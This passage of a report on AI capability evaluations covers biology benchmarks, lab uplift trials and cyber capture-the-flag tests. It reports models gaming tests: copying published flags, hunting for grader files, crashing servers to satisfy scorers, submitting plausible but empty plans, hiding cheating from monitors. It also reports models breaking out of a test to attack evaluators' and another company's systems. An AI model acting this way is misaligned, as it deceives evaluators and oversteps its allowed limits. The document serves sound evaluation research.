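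Each question comes with four to ten statements, any number of which may be true, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone who flips a coin for each statement gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. Looking for the odd one out is also less useful when several statements can be true, although the wording of an individual statement can still reveal whether it is true.

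This rule lowers scores and exaggerates differences in skill. Suppose every question has seven statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time. If the errors are unrelated, the expert gets 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of the questions right. A model that judges 91 percent of the statements correctly gets 0.91⁷, or 52 percent. The model's score is about two and a half times the expert's, although the model is only 11 points better at judging statements.

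These invented figures give scores close to the real ones. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models with downloadable weights, including the company's own, Beam. On the 107 questions without images in the July 2026 version of the test, experts scored 21.1 percent, Beam 52 percent and the best model, GLM-5.2, 56.4 percent.

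This human baseline is better than SQuAD's, which came from hurried crowdworkers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts taking tests in the VCT format had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The specialists' low scores may still mean that some official answers are debatable. But unless the VCT's questions have leaked, models have had no chance to learn its writers' habits the way SQuAD's systems could, so the models' higher scores are more likely to reflect knowledge.

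### Saturation and current scores

Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight AI developers in June 2025. Public question-and-answer tests made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The most common were the VCT, WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, DNA sequences and scientific figures.

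They considered the VCT much more informative than WMDP and LAB-Bench. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz. LAB-Bench was designed to measure whether models are useful research assistants, not whether they are dangerous. In one part, the model has to find an error inserted into a published procedure, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

WMDP and LAB-Bench were also close to saturation, where scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer distinguishes between models. Other biology tests had also moved toward saturation, with models scoring mostly below experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later.

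Developers disclosed too little about many of the remaining evaluations for anyone to judge them. In one of its tests, Anthropic set the threshold for significant risk at five times a baseline of 25 percent, or 125 percent, and did not say whether scores could exceed 100 percent. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about testing their models for biological risk.

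Ho and Berg concluded that the tests made it plausible that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but were not strong evidence of it. They therefore thought Anthropic had been largely justified in tightening its safeguards that May.

SecureBio has since released harder tests, and models have passed the experts on those too. In the November 2026 results from Reflection AI, the first two tests below cover molecular biology and work with dangerous human pathogens, in the same format as the VCT. The third, World-Class Biology, asks for free answers about research problems:

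| Test (questions) | Experts | Beam | Best of 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (200) | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (100) | 31 | 61 | 61 |
| World-Class Biology (96) | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

The expert figures are reference points from SecureBio, which says such a score is above the median expert's on the first two tests and above the average expert's on the third.

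World-Class Biology is the most useful of these for judging shortcuts because it has no answer options to exploit. The best model scored more than three times as high as the experts. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, using an explanation and a marking scheme written by experts. One grader, Kimi K2.6, is an earlier model from the same family as the top scorer, Kimi K3, so it may have favored Kimi K3's answers. But Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of favoritism when graders had an official answer to compare with, and only very large favoritism could explain such a gap. Clues in the options may inflate individual scores, but they cannot be the main reason models now do better than experts on biology questions.

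Developers often use these scores to compare models with each other rather than with experts. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) combines WMDP, LAB-Bench and the VCT with the company's private tests, and finds that its model does no better than similar open models. Reflection AI reasons in the same way. A giveaway that helps every model equally barely distorts this comparison. But "no more dangerous than existing models" is a much weaker claim than "safe", and it gets weaker as those models improve.

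### When low scores mislead

Ho and Berg agree with WMDP's creators that a low score is more informative than a high one. But a model can score low for reasons other than ignorance. Reflection AI told models to reply in a format that used a dollar sign as a placeholder, and some copied the dollar sign into their answers. The scoring program would have treated these answers as blank if the company hadn't corrected for it. On the VCT, a refusal to answer counts as a mistake.

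A low score is also weak evidence of what a model can do when it can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. The researchers note that the danger may be limited in such cases, because a person could have used the same search tool without the model. How limited it is depends on how much of the text the person could have understood alone.

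### Tests that require a finished piece of work

Some newer tests ask the model to produce something, with software tools and without any options. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a model has to complete three tasks. It designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can join into a longer sequence, disguises a sequence from the software that suppliers use to screen orders, and writes a program for a laboratory robot. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and leave out refusals:

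| Task | Experts, average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA design | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Disguise from screening | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Robot program | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Three of the eight models refused the screening task every time, and a fourth almost every time, so the range for that task covers only four models. Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, where an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote programs that assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts. A person passed photographs and error messages to the model.

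Liu and colleagues report that all the models did better than the median expert, but that is a low bar on at least two of the tasks. For DNA design, the published average and percentiles fit a pattern in which seven of the 12 experts scored zero, four scored 0.75 and one got full marks. In that case, the median expert scored zero. On the screening task, about half of the 13 experts must also have scored close to zero. The experts had doctorates in biology or similar experience, and had programmed in Python for at least two years. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA with a dedicated program rather than by writing code, and they found coding errors in several submissions. So, as with SQuAD, the human score partly reflects how well people coped with the format.

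These tests remove the clues in the options, but a model may look for other ways to pass. Reflection AI read its models' reasoning on two of the tasks and found that Beam had searched the test environment for files that might contain the grading program or the expected answers, but Beam found nothing useful. GLM-5.2 designed the DNA correctly every time with almost no mention of grading, so a model could get a perfect score without such searches. On the screening task, Beam often assumed that the graders would not check whether anyone could recover the original sequence, and submitted plans that only looked plausible. The graders gave these plans little or no credit.

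## Do high biology scores mean people can do more in a laboratory?

If a model scores higher than experts on a biology test with no giveaway clues, its score must reflect a good deal of biological knowledge. But someone using it to grow a virus would still have to ask the right questions, tell good advice from bad, and do the work by hand. Researchers call the benefit to such a person uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet.

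Two studies published in early 2026 measured how much AI models help novices, people with little or no training in biology. Participants in both studies used many of the same models, from around mid-2025. The models helped them a great deal with tasks at a computer but had no clear effect on how many people finished the work in a laboratory.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared people with and without AI models on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with and without models. Another 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and longer tasks. Each usually did one task, either with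 or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The paper states that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the probability p of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Without AI, accuracy was about 5 percent, so the odds were 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219, which is 18 percent. The paper reports "over 17%". Novices with AI gave about three and a half times as many right answers as those without it, but more than four in five of their answers were still wrong.

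On some tests, novices with AI outscored experts using the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while the experts scored 22.2. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the three scores were 41.3, 10.4 and 31.0. The AI group scored lower than the internet group on only one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, and the gap was slight (53.4 to 58.2). All participants had received the paper the task was based on, so a model could add less.

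Models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models scored 49.2 percent and novices with models scored 25.3 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. This is weak evidence that novices improved on the models, because a few participants had found the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers for this test early.

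A novice can do well on a written test by copying a model's answer. Of the participants with AI, 80.5 percent said that models had given them direct answers to key questions. This gave them a shortcut, since they could get the right answer without being able to work it out. Copying is not enough in a laboratory, and the researchers call it an urgent open question whether performance on the test transfers to laboratory work.

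### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of that question. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

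Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence, and together they model building a virus from its genetic code.

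Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. The participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Active Site had registered its main measure in advance: the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so, and five of the 76 in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also gives the success rates for each task:

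| Percent who succeeded | Internet only | With AI | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring volumes | 78 | 82 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 55 | 69 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18 | 16 | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 12 | 18 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 10 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.759 |

Nine people completed the core sequence, four of them in the AI group. P is the probability that random assignment would put at least four of the nine in that group if the models made no difference, which is 75.9 percent. The result is therefore what we would expect if the models didn't help, but so few people finished that it could also easily occur if they did.

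### Too few successes to detect a moderate effect

A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 150 participants would have given the trial 90 percent power.

The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and only 6.6 percent of the internet group completed them. With that success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI raised completion to about 12 percent (an odds ratio of 2). If AI raised it to about 17 percent (an odds ratio of 3), the chance was 73 percent.

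Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so data from the other tasks help estimate the effect on tasks with few successes. The model also accounts for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of people could do a task without AI, about 28 percent could do it with AI, but the true figure might be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent.

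The researchers ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. It still makes a very large effect unlikely. The roughly 3.5-fold improvement in the computer-based study is outside the interval, partly because some laboratory tasks left little room for improvement. A success rate of 78 percent, for example, cannot triple.

The results for intermediate steps look better for AI. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step except the final step of assembling DNA. This lead is less impressive than it sounds because anyone who gets far into a task also counts as having reached all the earlier steps, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on progress separately for each task, and the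 probability that AI had helped ranged from 81 to 96 percent.

The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). The researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for how many they tested, so this result could be due to chance. The models probably helped modestly, mostly with getting started and growing cells.

A smaller study had pointed the same way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task, getting harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. One person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group finished on the first attempt. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large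 in its favor would still occur by chance about one time in four.

After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for only two and three of these people, respectively, so one person in each group had completed every step without making the product. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably raised both groups' scores. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small for statistically significant results.

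They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a trial cannot detect uplift on a task that most people can already do. Active Site's core sequence nearly met that standard, but its results show the drawback of such hard tasks. If AI helps only moderately, few people in either group will finish, and a trial with 153 participants cannot detect the difference.

### Forecasters had expected more

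Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give their median forecasts for the core sequence:

| Percent completing the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
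|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but mainly because they expected novices to do well without AI. They predicted a smaller relative gain from the models than the superforecasters, whose forecast amounted to a doubling. There were only 17 virologists, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

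The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, the forecasters gave a median of 0.7 percent.

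The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. They made these forecasts before anyone had published a close look at why the AI group failed.

### A second look at the failures

Hong and colleagues' figures for assembling DNA seemed to show that most people had failed at the laboratory work itself. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task, and the researchers counted 56 of these as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded. If the other 44 failed despite having the right materials, the obvious explanation is that they lacked practical skill.

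In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organization RAND challenged this explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people who had requested the right pieces of DNA had also requested wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recounted, using what each person had actually done in their last attempt:

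| AI group, assembling DNA | First count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Requested the right pieces (first count) or used them (recount) | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 31 had chosen pieces or a method that could not have worked. The other 17 made workable choices and still failed. Among people whose choices could have worked, therefore, 12 of 29 (41 percent) succeeded, compared with 12 of 56 (21 percent) in the first count.

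The models often gave wrong advice, as Hong and colleagues had also noticed, even though one would expect a language model to be useful for choosing the pieces. That work requires no laboratory skill, since a person or model with the DNA sequences can do it on a computer. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but those requests were correct about as often.

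Rodriguez and colleagues call 41 percent an upper estimate, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory even if they had chosen well. Those who chose well may have been more careful throughout. The recount covers only the AI group, so it cannot show whether these people would have chosen better without a model.

The claim that hands-on skill was the barrier is therefore much weaker for this task, because more people had an unworkable plan than failed with a workable one. But practical skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The recount also does not explain the low success rate for producing the virus, which was 18 percent even with AI.

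Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had made workable choices and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32 percent of the AI group, twice the actual figure and well above the internet group's 18 percent. This estimate is optimistic for the reasons just given, and participants would still have had to grow the cells and produce the virus.

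The finding about newer models also comes from a computer-based test, so using it to predict laboratory performance requires the same kind of inference that failed in 2025. It is still better evidence than a general biology score because it concerns decisions that kept real participants from succeeding. This finding is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial is repeated, and to give less weight to forecasts that didn't take it into account.

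### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The recount bears on an older dispute about tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down or teach. Many people are reassured by the idea that a would-be attacker cannot get it from a chatbot. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers too many different things. Some of this knowledge is somatic, such as a steady hand. Some is "weak", meaning that experts could explain it but usually don't, and some is communal, meaning that it belongs to a team.

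They think it more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that a novice needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn manual techniques such as measuring liquids. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it.

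Part of their evidence is that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things. These numbers don't show much about what someone could do alone, since most of these students have teachers and laboratories.

Active Site's internet group is better evidence, because its members had no teacher. More than three quarters of them learned to measure small volumes to within 5 percent. More than half grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so people may pick up some hands-on skill by watching others. These results support Jia and colleagues on basic techniques. The low success rates on the other tasks show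 that basic techniques were not enough, but not which missing skill caused the failures.

Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. The trial therefore did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory and complete such a project alone.

Automation may reduce the need for some of these skills. In AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai, AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run it on laboratory machines, so the person making the request needs less practical skill (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of the equipment failures, and Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with the system.

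### Is this the same problem as in reading tests?

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating AI safety evaluations as experiments and asking what each one measured and what claims that supports. The computer-based study measured the answers people submitted, so it supports claims about answering questions with a model's help. The laboratory trial measured whether participants' samples met a standard, and high scores in the computer-based study did not carry over to finishing laboratory work.

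The results for assembling DNA are the most like those from reading tests, because in both cases a real skill carried over only partly to a similar problem. Active Site picked the models partly for their scores on biology tests, including one about planning this kind of work, but the models often gave wrong advice when novices described a real task in their own words. Systems that did well on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia lost 14 points or more on questions about Reddit posts and product reviews.

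But a reading system takes both tests on its own, so if its score drops when people's scores do not, the weakness is in the system. The laboratory trial measured a person and a model together. Even a model with perfect knowledge could fail to help a user who asked vague questions or contaminated the cells. So the trial's result is not evidence that the models had passed their biology tests through shortcuts.

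The users were probably part of the problem. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write biology test questions in technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that models would have helped them.

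The trial could therefore understate what the same models can do for other users. Luca Righetti, who helped lead the trial, is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR (2026) notes that users may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist can spot bad advice and ask a better question, so the result doesn't show how much AI would help experts.

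Better computer-based tests could narrow the gap. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that models' recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that should, in theory, matter more for real risks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

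Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, so Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large ones, finding the exact points where AI helps or misleads people, and turning those points into tests that any model can take. Choosing the DNA pieces in Active Site's trial would make a good test, because the task has a clear right answer and 27 people in the AI group got it wrong.

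## Do cyber tests measure hacking skill or ways around the task?

In most biology tests, a model answers questions. In many cyber tests, the model works as an agent that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. An agent can take shortcuts that a model answering questions cannot, such as looking up a published solution or searching the test computer for the answer.

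### How a capture-the-flag test works

Many cyber tests consist of capture-the-flag tasks, which come from contests where people practice hacking. The organizers hide a string of text, called the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or website. Contestants have to find the weakness and use it to get the flag.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 of these tasks, from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, into a test for AI models. One task is a website that asks for a password and several one-time codes. The model gets a copy of the site's code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. In the code, it can find the username and password, as well as a programming error that lets a user bypass the one-time codes. It then has to use both on the running site to get the real flag. A program scores the model's answer 1 if it matches the real flag and 0 if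 it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest. These times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The models they tested in 2024 solved no task that had taken people more than 11 minutes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described the test as essentially saturated by Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organizations.

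As with SQuAD, the scoring program checks only the final answer. Contestants often publish their solutions after a contest, sometimes including the flag, and a model that copies a flag gets the same score as one that finds the weakness. Hiding part of the task, as researchers did with SNLI, would not expose this shortcut, because the published solution is outside the task. To detect copying, evaluators have to read the transcript, the record of what the model did.

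### Contaminated solutions and gamed graders

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old transcripts for shortcuts of this kind, which researchers usually call cheating. Hamin and Edelman described the results and divided the shortcuts into two categories.

Solution contamination occurs when a model gets information that reveals the answer and that it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. For example, the model may find a published solution online. The test computer can also leak the answer. CAISI discovered that it had accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where agents found it.

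In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. CAISI saw this on CVE-Bench, a test in which models have to attack a server through one particular known flaw. The scoring program checks only for the effect of the attack, such as whether the server has stopped responding. Some models flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, instead of using the flaw. At least 4.8 percent of the CVE-Bench logs contained a success of this kind.

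Many attempts to get around the task failed. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing flags on Cybench, and all of them tried it at least once, but none ever guessed correctly.

### Why the estimates range from 0.3 to 37 percent

Estimates of how common successful shortcuts are on Cybench differ by a factor of more than 100. Hamin and Edelman give a lower bound of 0.3 percent of logs. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found signs of cheating in 37.1 percent of passes. They also cite an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and others that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 percent.

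Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under each of three sets of instructions, with up to 30 minutes per task. The first set did not mention cheating. The "standard" set told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution. The "severe" set listed the forbidden actions and warned that the run was monitored and that any violation would count as a failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and a person settled the cases they could not resolve.

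The estimates differ partly because they use different denominators. The 37.1 percent is 78 of 210 passes, whereas CAISI's 0.3 percent is a share of all logs, including failures. As a share of all 506 runs, 78 is 15.4 percent, still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

The models and their tools also differed. CAISI's logs came from older models, and only two of them, o3 and GPT-5, had solved a Cybench task by finding a solution online. These models had to reach the internet through general coding tools. Kouremetis and colleagues gave every model a search tool and, in the first version, did not forbid using it to look up solutions.

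Finally, Kouremetis and colleagues defined cheating more broadly than CAISI did. They counted a search for the solution even if it returned nothing useful, while CAISI counted only solutions that were due to cheating. Some of the 78 passes may therefore have been honest solutions by models that had also searched and found nothing useful. With the severe instruction, the share of passes with signs of cheating fell to 5.9 percent, not far from the 3.4 percent in the April audit. So the estimates conflict less than they seem to, and none of them is a general rate of cheating for AI models.

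The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured attempts on its own capture-the-flag tasks, whether or not they succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* states that all the models tested tried to cheat some of the time, although each task had rules and nobody had prompted them to break them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the institute's chart. The table compares them with the share of Cybench runs in which the same models attempted to cheat:

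| Percent of runs with an attempt | UK tests | Cybench, no instruction | Cybench, standard | Cybench, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 | 56.5 | 30.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 | 43.5 | 21.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 | – | – | – |

The Cybench figures are rough because each comes from only 23 runs, and the two studies used different tasks. But for all three models in both studies, the British rate is well below the Cybench rate without an instruction. This fits the idea that stated rules reduce cheating without ending it.

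AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning was not much help in detecting it either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions. AISI therefore also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

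### Raw scores too high, clean scores too low

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting two figures. The pass rate is the share of tasks that a model passes by any means, and the solve rate is the share it passes with no sign of cheating. These are their totals:

| | Runs | Passes | Clean passes | Pass rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 506 | 210 | 132 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
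| Standard instruction | 483 | 204 | 174 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe instruction | 506 | 185 | 174 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent cleanly. When they were told not to cheat, they solved 34 to 36 percent cleanly. The 41.5 percent therefore overstated what they could do without shortcuts, and the 26.1 percent understated it, because a model that looks up a solution might also have been able to solve the task itself.

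The standard condition has fewer runs because Kouremetis and colleagues excluded Grok 4.20, which had ended most of its runs in that condition almost immediately. Excluding it from all three conditions gives solve rates of 26.9, 36.0 and 35.8 percent, so the difference in models does not explain the rise.

The most striking case is Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 of the 23 tasks without an instruction, but only eight cleanly. In one of those runs, it began taking a program apart, recognized the task as a known contest problem, and downloaded the official solution. With the standard instruction it passed 20 tasks, all cleanly. With the severe instruction it passed only 14, again all cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination once and estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance. The drop of six is larger than that, so the severe instruction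 may have prevented some legitimate solutions, but with 22 models tested, one could also drop that much by chance.

The results by task show where the raw score was wrong. On five of the 23 tasks, every pass without an instruction involved cheating. These five account for 40 of the 78 cheated passes. Dividing the tasks accordingly gives:

| Percent of runs | Passed, no instruction | Clean, no instruction | Clean, standard | Clean, severe |
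|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks that models almost never solved cleanly | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two tasks that models solved cleanly only when told not to cheat | 45 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| The other 18 tasks | 43 | 33 | 44 | 42 |

On the 18 tasks, the models solved about as many cleanly under instruction as they had passed by any means without it, so the raw score was about right and the clean score was about ten points too low. On the first three tasks, the raw score came almost entirely from access to published solutions. This division groups a small number of tasks by their results, so the exact figures would probably not repeat. Still, it shows that cheating can hide a lack of skill on one task and make no difference to the score on another.

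A pass doesn't prove skill even when the transcript shows no shortcut, because the model may remember the solution from its training data and have no need to search for it. Zhang and colleagues chose recent contests to reduce this risk, and nearly half of their tasks were newer than the training data of almost all the models they tested. That protection weakens with every new generation of models. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that public security tests age quickly, as people patch the flaws and publish explanations that later models may learn from.

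Developers still usually publish raw scores. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at reports from the seven companies whose models they had tested. Four had evaluated cyber abilities, and none of those reported checking the results for cheating. Anthropic had reported a pass rate of nearly 100 percent on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6. In the new experiment, that model solved between 12 and 17 of the 23 tasks cleanly, depending on the instruction. It had only one attempt and half an hour per task, so cheating may not explain the whole difference.

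### When the way around the task is hacking

In a cyber test, taking a shortcut may require the skill that evaluators want to measure. This differs from a reading comprehension test, where a system that finds the right span of text by matching words has shown no sign of reading. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that cheating and competence in cyber tests are "expressions of the same underlying capability", because a model that can find weaknesses in its target can also find them in the test environment.

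This is true of only some shortcuts. In the Cybench experiment without an instruction, 161 of the 167 runs in which a model tried to cheat included a web search, which requires no hacking. Only 15 included probing the test environment, sometimes alongside a web search, and much of that probing was looking through files for the flag. Instructions changed the mix. With the severe instruction, 25 runs included web searches and 20 included probing, and seven models that had not probed the environment before did so.

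AISI describes a case much closer to real hacking, in which a setup mistake made one task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less well built. The correct score for this run would be zero, but the transcript is evidence of both skill and a willingness to go outside the limits of a task.

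A model's hacking skill and its tendency to look for ways around the task are separate properties. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found that more capable models cheated consistently more or less often, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI built after its models broke out of a cyber test and into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the earlier test and surrounded them with decoy systems to see whether a model would attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests. Astra, which is newer and more capable, never did and still solved some of the tasks. Unless Astra recognized the decoys, it was both a better hacker than Sol and less inclined to take shortcuts.

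### Simulated networks

Tests with no solution to look up give better evidence of hacking skill. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

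AISI put weaknesses in both networks for the models to find. Nobody defended the networks, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

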